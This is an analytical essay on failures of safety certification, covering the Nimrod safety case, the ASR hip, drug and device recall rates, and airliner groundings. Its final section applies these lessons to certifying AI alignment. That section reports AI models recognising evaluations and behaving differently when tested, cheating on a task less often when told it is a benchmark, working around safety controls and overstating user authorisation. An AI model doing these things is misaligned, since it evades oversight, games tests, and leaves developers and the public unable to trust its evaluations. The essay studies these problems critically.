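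The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished 18 months earlier. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a team at the ministry did the third, and the defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each of them failed:

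1. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The duct fire, Hazard H73, was both. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
2. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully before accepting them. It later classed the duct fire as "Tolerable".
3. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

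Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the explosion risk had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologized for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Haddon-Cave later said that few people at the Nimrod's home base had heard of the safety case and that none had helped to write it.

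Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But the aircraft had changed during those years. Its makers installed the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. The Nimrod had flown with all three for only about 15 years when the safety case was finished, and the RAF had begun using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s.

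Even if the aircraft had never been modified, a record without fires would have proved little. For illustration, if the fleet had flown 500,000 hours without such a fire, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one fire in about 167,000 hours. The record was also less clean than people assumed. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave describes fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had come to seem normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call".

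The coroner accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both points and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference, but he said a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He thought years of budget cuts and reorganization had distracted the ministry from safety. An independent military regulator began work in April 2010, and its manual on safety cases now uses the Nimrod's as an example of what can go wrong.

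### The case for lenient rules

Stricter rules also harm people, but these victims are harder to identify than a patient who can sue the manufacturer when a metal hip fails. Someone who spends five more years in pain because a better hip is still in trials usually doesn't know that the trials are the reason. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments, passed after thalidomide, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without improving their average quality. The decline had begun before 1962, so the amendments did not cause all of it, but long trials do delay good treatments along with bad ones.

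Littlewood and Strigini, who were skeptical of claims that software was very reliable, made a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger to patients. Computerized flight controls can likewise protect an aircraft from pilot error. An authority that rejected every system not proven nearly perfect would sometimes keep a more dangerous one in use.

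Cost matters most for chemicals. Cancer studies in rodents for all 62,000, at about $2 million each, would have cost more than $120 billion, and many of the chemicals were produced in small amounts or reached few people. The European Union adopted a compromise in 2007 that requires companies to supply safety data to keep selling a chemical, but the amount depends on how much they make or import.

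A trial of the ASR could have given 300 patients the new hip and 300 an older one with a 5 percent replacement rate after five years. At the rates known in 2010, surgeons would have replaced about 39 of the new hips and 15 of the old, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. But a trial begun in 2005 would have ended in 2010, the year of the recall. Requiring such trials before sale would have spared nearly all of the 37,000 American patients, but it would also have delayed every good new hip by five years.

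Australia detected the problem sooner without keeping new hip implants off the market. Its national registry recorded almost every hip replacement in the country and had identified a high failure rate in the ASR by 2007. DePuy withdrew the device there in December 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall. The United States had no national hip registry at the time, so American surgeons could keep implanting the ASR without knowing how often it failed in other surgeons' patients.

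## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The ASR hip implant and the Nimrod patrol aircraft both stayed in use partly because people took a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. This is one of seven causes that recur in the cases. "Yes" marks a cause with strong evidence, "Partly" marks one with weaker evidence or a smaller role, and a blank means there is little sign of the cause.

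| Case | Failure lay outside the tests | A number rested on an unsupported assumption | Backups shared a weakness | Applicant supplied the evidence | Adverse signal explained away | Silence counted as safety | Schedule or money pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Partly | Yes | | Yes | Partly | | |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Reactor Safety Study | | Yes | Yes | Partly | | | |
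| Challenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Therac-25 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Bank risk models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Vioxx | Partly | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Partly | |
| Deepwater Horizon | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
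| ASR hip | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Untested chemicals | Yes | | | Yes | | Yes | Partly |
| Nimrod | Partly | Partly | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

In every case, the party that wanted approval supplied at least some of the evidence. That does not show that this arrangement was the main cause of the failures, because applicants also supply the evidence for approvals that turn out well. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on another accident researcher, quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's complaint that accident investigations examine only systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not.

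A blank in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a cause was absent. Merck, Grünenthal and DePuy all had a lot of money at stake, but the last column includes only signs of pressure on particular decisions. Congress investigated the 737 MAX at length, whereas the Therac-25 never had an official inquiry, so some rows may have more entries partly because those cases were investigated more thoroughly.

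Choosing causes also takes judgment. In 1995, an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo and the computer selected a different beacon. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists seven explanations for this slip, from a rushed pilot to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, so if an investigator picks only one, the choice may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

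Some causes tend to occur together. In 10 of the 11 cases where the failure lay at least partly outside what the tests covered, people also took the absence of bad results as evidence of safety. A hazard that nobody tests for produces no bad test results, so the technology appears safe. At Macondo, by contrast, the test did indicate a leak, and the people on the rig explained the result away.

### What people could have known beforehand

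In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34 percent, compared with about 57 percent among those who had read that the British won. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and their estimates shifted toward the ending they had read. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still rated it too likely.

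In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterward, when participants believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they really had.

Readers of an accident report know the outcome, and investigators have already picked out the relevant warnings for them. People at the time saw those warnings among many others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, write that the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights despite a problem that NASA had not fully resolved. If one of those problems was going to destroy a Shuttle, officials with time to reexamine 100 at random would have had about a 3 percent chance of including it.

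The defense that a danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker when someone recorded the danger in advance. Boeing had its test pilot's simulator result, Roger Boisjoly had warned in writing about the Shuttle's joints, and BAE Systems had listed the Nimrod's duct fire as an open hazard. Nobody had written anything comparable about thalidomide and missing limbs, or about the timing error in the Therac-25. Vioxx and Macondo fall in between, because the people in charge had seen the troubling result but disagreed with others about what it meant.

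An organization that had a record of a danger and still called its technology safe was not necessarily dishonest. TEPCO doubted the earthquake scenario behind its highest flood estimate, as did the government's disaster planners, and NASA's managers had persuaded themselves that damaged O-rings were acceptable. At Hamaoka, however, employees manipulated the earthquake data, and BAE Systems deliberately hid how much of the Nimrod's safety case was unfinished. People who conceal a weakness in the evidence may still believe the technology is safe, which can make the concealment feel harmless to them.

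### Complexity and neglected warnings

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear plants, will eventually fail however well people manage them. These systems are both complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in the sociology department seldom harms the physics department.

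Every large system has small faults, and a few of their countless possible combinations will be disastrous. John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes the Three Mile Island accident as a combination of faults that were each unremarkable. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that supplied cold water. The backup valves were closed, a hanging tag hid the light that showed they were closed, and another light showed the wrong position for a relief valve.

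Perrow's theory explains few of the other cases. It barely applies to thalidomide or the ASR hip, which had no intricate machinery to go wrong. Perrow thought that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure, and he did not count Challenger as a normal accident. The Therac-25's timing error, in which two routines interfered with each other, is closer to one, but better management could have prevented most of the overdoses that followed the first.

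Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. They agree that redundancy and added safety devices can backfire. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep airplanes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. *Accidents, Normal*, by Perrow, also describes how separation rules loosened the coupling in that system. Other researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex systems with few accidents, but Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are loosely coupled, so their safety supports Perrow's theory.

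The British sociologist Barry Turner took almost the opposite view in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), arguing that a large disaster was most unlikely to result from random events alone. His study of public inquiries suggested that disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs build up unnoticed. People may concentrate on a "decoy" problem, dismiss complaints from outsiders, fail to follow regulations that are out of date or that they don't know about, or avoid thinking about the worst outcome. Information about the danger may also be hard to handle or interpret.

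This describes many of the cases well. Engine fires were a decoy for the Comet's investigators, as a faulty switch was for AECL. The neurologist Voss, who asked about nerve damage, and the hospital in Yakima were outsiders whose inquiries the manufacturers brushed aside. But an investigator can find contradictory events in the history of almost any organization, including those that never have a disaster, so Turner's theory gives a manager with 3,000 waivers little help in deciding which to worry about. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

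### Well-founded beliefs that prove false

Downer thinks both theories miss a kind of failure he calls the epistemic accident, in which an engineering belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons for holding it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

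Boeing had divided the airplane's skin into ten-inch panels with straps around them, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers drove 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin tore as they had predicted. They also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, and it developed no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded, while the Aloha airplane was 19 years old and had flown in salty air with poorly bonded joints. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one that the straps could not stop.

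Engineers rely on existing theory to decide which conditions a test should include. If the theory is wrong, the test may leave out the condition that would expose the mistake. Downer therefore expects more epistemic accidents in novel designs. He also expects them to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief, whereas the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never happen again. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an excerpt from his later work, adds that engineers must account for more obscure conditions with each tenfold increase in required reliability, which makes a hidden mistake more likely to matter.

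Of these cases, the Comet fits the idea best, and Downer cites it, although he repeats the popular story about square windows. Even in that case, de Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that earlier loading might have lengthened the test section's life, and the company could have tested a fresh section. The idea explains the 737 MAX and the Nimrod poorly, because people inside the organizations already had evidence against the reassuring belief.

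Downer concedes that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organizational errors, and he offers no simple way to tell which ones do. He recognizes that companies could use his idea to escape blame. The cause of the Aloha accident is open to dispute, since the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance and the airline answered that it had met the FAA's requirements. But if epistemic accidents tend to recur, the excuse should not work for long. The first accident is evidence against the belief, and anyone who wants to keep relying on it should then have to show that it still holds.

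### Control and ritual

Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, not just of preventing failures. A controller, which may be a pilot, a computer program, a manager or a regulator, acts on a model of the system and uses feedback to keep that model accurate. If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) applies this to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor when an unexpected reaction produced gas. Liquid also rose in a connected vessel, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas too. The reactor exploded even though the protective devices worked as designed. Everyone had believed that the warming fluid could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the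 catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Boeing similarly failed to repeat its analysis after redesigning MCAS.

The theory explains such changes well, but it is hard to refute because almost any accident fits the description "inadequate control". It also explains less well why someone with an accurate picture would hide it. Evidence for the hazard analysis method built on the theory is still limited, and Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. In the one she considers most useful, experts applied an established method called HAZOP to a fertilizer plant. They recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement involved in a later hydrogen fire. A single case can show that HAZOP misses hazards, but not how often Leveson's method would find them.

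The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become rituals. Auditors find it easier to check an organization's control procedures than the work itself, so organizations learn to produce procedures that auditors can check. When an audit fails, people usually ask for more auditing.

The Nimrod's safety case fits this criticism closely. According to Leveson, government inspectors at Moerdijk checked that Shell had the right documents but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. After the financial crisis, LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) remarked that many risk management tools seemed to have provided "only an illusion of control". But Power's critique does not explain the Comet, whose makers ran a demanding physical test and wanted to know the answer. Inspection can also still be useful, since the reviewers of the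 Reactor Safety Study found serious errors by checking its calculations.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Broader testing helps most when an ordinary experiment could reveal a hazard that nobody has looked for. A test on a cabin that had never been overloaded, a study in pregnant rabbits or a trial with 600 hip patients would probably have exposed the danger. More testing would have helped less with the 737 MAX, because Boeing already had a worrying simulator result and did not give it to the FAA.

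Independent reviewers are good at finding unsupported numbers if they can see the underlying work, which Japan's new regulator could not at Hamaoka. When a company might be hiding something, reviewers need the discarded results and the right to choose some of the tests themselves. If they only ask for more tests, a dishonest company has more results to select from.

Protecting dissenters helps only if someone already suspects the danger and can report it to a person with the power to act. At Chubu, raising concerns with senior managers achieved nothing, but a tip to the regulator started an investigation. Job protection alone would not have saved Challenger, because Thiokol's engineers did object. A rule that postponed the launch until someone had answered their objection would have helped more.

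Monitoring a technology in use works when failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while they are counted. The hip implant failures recorded in Australia's registry met both conditions. Regulators can't monitor a reactor's tsunami defences this way, because the first failure may be the disaster. They can watch for near misses instead, such as the duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

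Regulators can also ground an aircraft type after its first unexplained crash until investigators find the cause and engineers correct it. That rule would have saved everyone aboard the second Comet and the second 737 MAX, but it would also ground many sound airplanes after crashes that had nothing to do with their design.

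## How often safety certification is wrong

The thirteen cases compared above cannot show how often safety certification is wrong, because each is known for having failed. If one regulator approved 1,000 products and 10 proved dangerous, while another approved 1,000 and 200 proved dangerous, histories of the ten worst failures of each would be equally alarming. The failure rate matters because a rule that grounds every airliner after an unexplained crash causes little needless disruption if most certificates are unsound, and a great deal if nearly all are sound.

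Causes are hard to judge when investigators study only the products that failed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approved products fail, and investigators find that somebody had dismissed a warning in 9 of the 10 cases. How much this matters depends on how often people also dismissed warnings about the 990 products nobody investigated.

| | Dismissed warnings are rare among sound products | Dismissed warnings are common among sound products |
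|---|---|---|
| Failed products with a dismissed warning | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound products with a dismissed warning | 99 of 990 | 891 of 990 |
| Failure rate after a dismissed warning | 8.3% | 1% |
| Failure rate without one | 0.1% | 1% |

A dismissed warning multiplies the risk by about 74 in the first column and makes no difference in the second, but the ten case histories would read the same in both cases. Only a count that includes the products that turned out well can distinguish between them.

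### Drugs

In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a count of safety events among all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017 there had been 123, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The events affected 71 drugs, or 32 percent. Patient Care Online names the withdrawn drugs as valdecoxib (a painkiller of the same type as Vioxx), tegaserod (for irritable bowel syndrome) and efalizumab (for psoriasis). Vioxx is not in the count because the FDA approved it in 1999.

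The failure rate is 1.4 percent or 32 percent, depending on what counts as a failure. Neither figure measures false assurance directly, because a new warning may mean that the original evidence was weak, or only that doctors later learned something no reasonable trial would have shown.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, extended the count to 560 drugs approved through 2019. Over a median of about 12 years, the FDA took safety action on 130 of them, or 23 percent. The share withdrawn for safety was again 1.4 percent, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. This only partly confirms the earlier rate, because the larger group includes the same drugs from 2001 to 2010.

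*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. It found later safety actions for 36 of them, or 69 percent. Most of these were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which the other two studies did not count, so the 69 percent is not directly comparable with their rates. Two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons. If the true withdrawal rate were 1.4 percent, about one in six groups of 52 drugs would still have two or more withdrawals.

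### Medical devices

Research on medical devices shows that looking only at failures can mislead people about which route to market is riskier. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011) examined how each device on the FDA's list of high-risk recalls for 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Most had come through 510(k), the "substantial equivalence" route that admitted the ASR hip. Many readers concluded that 510(k) was the more dangerous route.

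In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed, to the end of 2019, every device that reached the American market from 2008 to 2017. A class I recall is the most serious kind.

| | 510(k) clearance | Full premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled for any reason | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |
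| Share of all devices with a class I recall | 93% | 7% |

Devices cleared through the 510(k) route made up 93 percent of those with a class I recall, but 99 percent of all devices. A device with full approval was therefore about seven times as likely to have a class I recall as one cleared through 510(k).

The comparison can't show whether clinical trials make devices safer, because the FDA requires full approval for devices whose failure can kill, such as pacemakers, and often monitors them more closely afterward. To find out, researchers would need to compare equally dangerous devices that took different routes to market.

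A newer study looked only at high-risk devices used for treatment. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that of 193 such devices the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023, 35 percent had a serious recall by July 2025 and 10 percent had a class I recall. Most of the recalls had causes that existed before the devices were sold, often in the design. Hardly anything the FDA knew at approval predicted which devices would be recalled, but one exception was the quality of the main trial. A third of the devices tested without a control group had a class I recall, compared with 6 percent of those tested against a control group treated at the same time. The trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months, and the typical recall came 2.6 years after approval.

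### Airliners

Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). From 2021 to 2025 they had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

These figures cover much more than faulty certification. Two crashes caused most of the deaths in 2025, and one of them was a collision with an Army helicopter near Washington. Over the five years, jets registered in Africa had about 38 times as many accidents per flight as jets registered in North Asia, although airlines in both regions fly many of the same models. Differences in maintenance, airports and training must explain much of that gap. Investigators completed only 63 percent of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019 to 2023, so nobody can sort all the crashes by cause.

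A better measure of certification is the share of airliner types that authorities later grounded for a design fault. The FAA had grounded only two whole jetliner fleets before it grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, according to the Seattle television station KING 5. These were the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. European authorities grounded the Comet in 1954 and the Concorde in 2000. In November 2025 the FAA also grounded the MD-11, by then a cargo airplane, after one lost an engine on takeoff.

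The Comet, Concorde, the 787 and the MAX clearly had design faults. The other two are harder to classify, because investigators blamed the DC-10's lost engine on maintenance and the MD-11 that crashed was 34 years old. Manufacturers have put roughly 60 to 80 types of jet airliner into service, depending on how one counts variants, so these cases make up somewhere between 5 and 10 percent of types. The blog Live and Let's Fly uses a broader list and counts the 787 as the eighth type grounded. Some serious design faults did not lead to a grounding. The FAA did not ground the DC-10 in 1974 after a badly designed cargo door brought down a Turkish Airlines flight, killing 346 people.

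Boeing expected the 787's lithium-ion batteries to overheat dangerously less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so within the first 52,000. Nobody died. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures that early was about 1 in 74,000.

Passengers should look at the figure of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, but a regulator deciding whether to certify a new aircraft type should pay more attention to the other figure, between one in 10 and one in 20.

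### Downer's explanation of airline safety

Most airliners have been about as reliable as the FAA predicted, even though tests cannot establish that a critical system will fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain how this is possible.

His explanation, like his idea of the epistemic accident, starts from the gaps in any test. To check whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and still argue about the right species, number and speed. Airliners need such high reliability that even small differences between the test and a real bird strike could matter.

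Downer concludes that the FAA actually judges a new airliner's reliability from the record of earlier models, not from tests as its paperwork implies. It checks that the design changes will do no harm, then assumes that the new model will be about as reliable. This works because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical airplanes almost continuously, which exposes rare faults. Investigators then search hard for the causes, sometimes combing the ocean floor for years. Manufacturers also change their designs so slowly that lessons from one model still apply to the next. They adopted composite materials and electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

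Concorde is his example of what happens without this caution. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and twice the speed of other airliners, and for 24 years it had no fatal accident. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, so the single crash in 2000 gave Concorde a far worse record per flight than ordinary jets. One crash is weak evidence, though, because an airliner that crashed once in a million flights would have had a 5 percent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

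Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) develops this argument and concludes that aviation's methods transfer poorly to other technologies. His main contrast is with nuclear reactors, of which only about 400, of many designs, were operating in 2011. After an accident, the industry tends to argue that its other plants are different. Downer points out that if an accident at one design is irrelevant to the rest, that design's years of safe operation are irrelevant to them too. Some evidence from medicine also fits his view of design changes. According to MedTech Dive, researchers linked modifications to approved high-risk devices with a 32 percent higher risk of a class I recall, though they could not show that the changes caused the recalls.

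Downer's argument is weakest in its idea of a stable design. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers regard composites as a radical innovation, and Downer sets their opinion aside. Without an independent measure of novelty, it is too easy to call a change modest when it succeeds and radical when it fails. The 737 MAX is also a problem for his argument, because it was derived from a much older design. In The MIT Press Reader, he attributes its crashes to avoidable errors at a company whose culture had declined. That is plausible, but it means passengers can rely on a long service record only while the manufacturer takes care over each change.

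Even so, he is probably right that long service has done more than certification tests to make airliners reliable, though he still calls rigorous analysis vital.

### Mistakes that the counts leave out

All these rates miss harms that are too diffuse to trace. Suppose a drug raises its users' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. Among a million users, it causes 1,000 extra heart attacks a year. A one-year trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Doctors could not tell which heart attacks the drug had caused, as with Vioxx. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused an injury so unusual that an obstetrician in Sydney suspected the drug after three births.

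Harm is also slow to appear when few people use a product. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases went roughly eight times as long as other drugs before their first safety action.

The opposite mistake is to keep a safe product from people who need it. There seems to be no count of wrongly refused drugs to compare with the counts of withdrawals, and one would be hard to make because a refused drug has no record of use. Comparing countries helps a little. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that Americans were dying because the FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, a class of heart drugs already in use in Britain. He had a good case for the class as a whole, but one of the drugs, practolol, damaged some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

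Fear of harm can also remove a sound drug after approval. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs that have left the American market since 1955, 78 of them banned by the FDA and 88 withdrawn by their makers. (The division is not entirely reliable, since they list Vioxx as banned although Merck withdrew it.) The 88 include doxylamine, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, which its maker stopped selling in 1983 after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. The FDA later determined that the drug had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, and in 2013 it approved the same combination of ingredients again, after 30 years in which pregnant women had no approved drug for nausea.

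Suppose one more year of trials would have caught every drug that later proved too dangerous to sell. At a withdrawal rate of 1.4 percent, the extra year would have delayed about 70 sound drugs for each dangerous one it stopped. The delay would be worthwhile only if a typical dangerous drug did more harm than the good 70 sound drugs do in a year. Vioxx, which is estimated to have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, may have been that harmful, but a withdrawn drug with few users would not be.

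It is also unclear whether slower reviews make drugs safer. Among more recent approvals, drugs that the FDA reviewed for over 400 days had safety actions sooner than the others. But reviewers probably spend longest on drugs that already worry them, so this does not mean that long reviews are useless.

### Which rates apply to something new

The airline accident rate is the least suitable guide to a first-of-its-kind technology, because it reflects decades of corrections to one basic design. The 510(k) rate is nearly as unsuitable, since every device it covers resembles an older one. The share of airliner types grounded is more relevant, and it might be higher for truly new designs. The first jet airliner and Concorde were both grounded after fatal crashes, and Concorde's Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights. But choosing examples in hindsight again favors failures.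 The Boeing 747 was also new, as the first wide-body airliner, and the FAA never grounded it.

High-risk devices and new drugs offer the best comparison because many are new in some important respect and researchers have followed whole groups of them, including those that did not fail. Between about 1 and 10 percent have the most serious failures, which are class I recalls and safety withdrawals. Of the 193 high-risk devices, 57 (nearly 30 percent) were the first of their kind. These were not significantly more likely to be recalled, but a group that small would reveal only a large difference.

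A reasonable first guess is therefore that safety certification is wrong 1 to 10 percent of the time for a new technology that developers have tested on real users, and whose failures are easy to recognize and harm people one at a time. The guess should be higher if the tests were weaker than a clinical trial. The rates for drugs and devices are a poor guide for a technology like a reactor, which has few copies and whose failures are too harmful to wait for and count. A regulator would have to rely on tests and models, and reactor cores have so far melted several times as often as the best-known early model predicted.

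## What carries over to certifying an AI system as aligned

No authority yet certifies an AI system as aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The closest equivalent is a developer's own decision to release a model, together with the document that explains it, called a system card. The American AI company Anthropic published one on 1 September 2026 for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It does not conclude that the model is aligned, and it describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls or overstated what a user had authorized. Anyone who remembers only the rating may think it covers more than it does, as people have with certificates in older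 industries.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Unlike a Comet cabin in a water tank, a language model can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they studied could make this distinction at rates well above chance. Given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 percent of the time and the best about 89 percent. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

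That study measured what models can do when asked. A model might never consider the question on its own, but there are signs that some do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognized which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it covers differs between test prompts and real ones, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state this awareness.

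A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for certification if it changes the model's behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded Mythos 5.1 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its system card, which reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from an internal audit, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea whether the choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much.

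A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour". The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice used only one task, spent a couple of days on the work, and calls it very tentative.

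OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they report that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the sentence about "agent behaviour" announced a test and also hinted that it was about conduct. Both results would make sense if models' behaviour depends on what the test appears to be looking for.

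A test that makes a model look worse than it is will do less harm than one that flatters it, but a developer has to know which kind it has, and the answer may change with the next model. Running more tests does not solve the problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, so that only the unrecognized tests provide evidence about real use. If it recognizes a share d of n tests and passes them all, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that the results cannot rule out:

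3 / (n × (1 − d))

| Share of 30,000 clean tests that the model recognized | Highest real failure rate they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 |
| All | No limit |

Even this is generous, because it assumes that the unrecognized tests are typical of real use. The most important tests may be the easiest to recognize, since they put a model in extreme situations it would seldom meet otherwise. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three such scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so the results might not represent its behavior in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). That was a good reason to distrust the results, but it left outsiders without usable evidence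 about those situations.

### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. The FAA depended on Boeing's employees in a similar way, but it could at least refuse a certificate.

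Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report omits many of the company's indicators of how fast AI is accelerating its research, because Anthropic considers them sensitive. The report still includes a long list of the model's failings, and a developer that published less would look safer.

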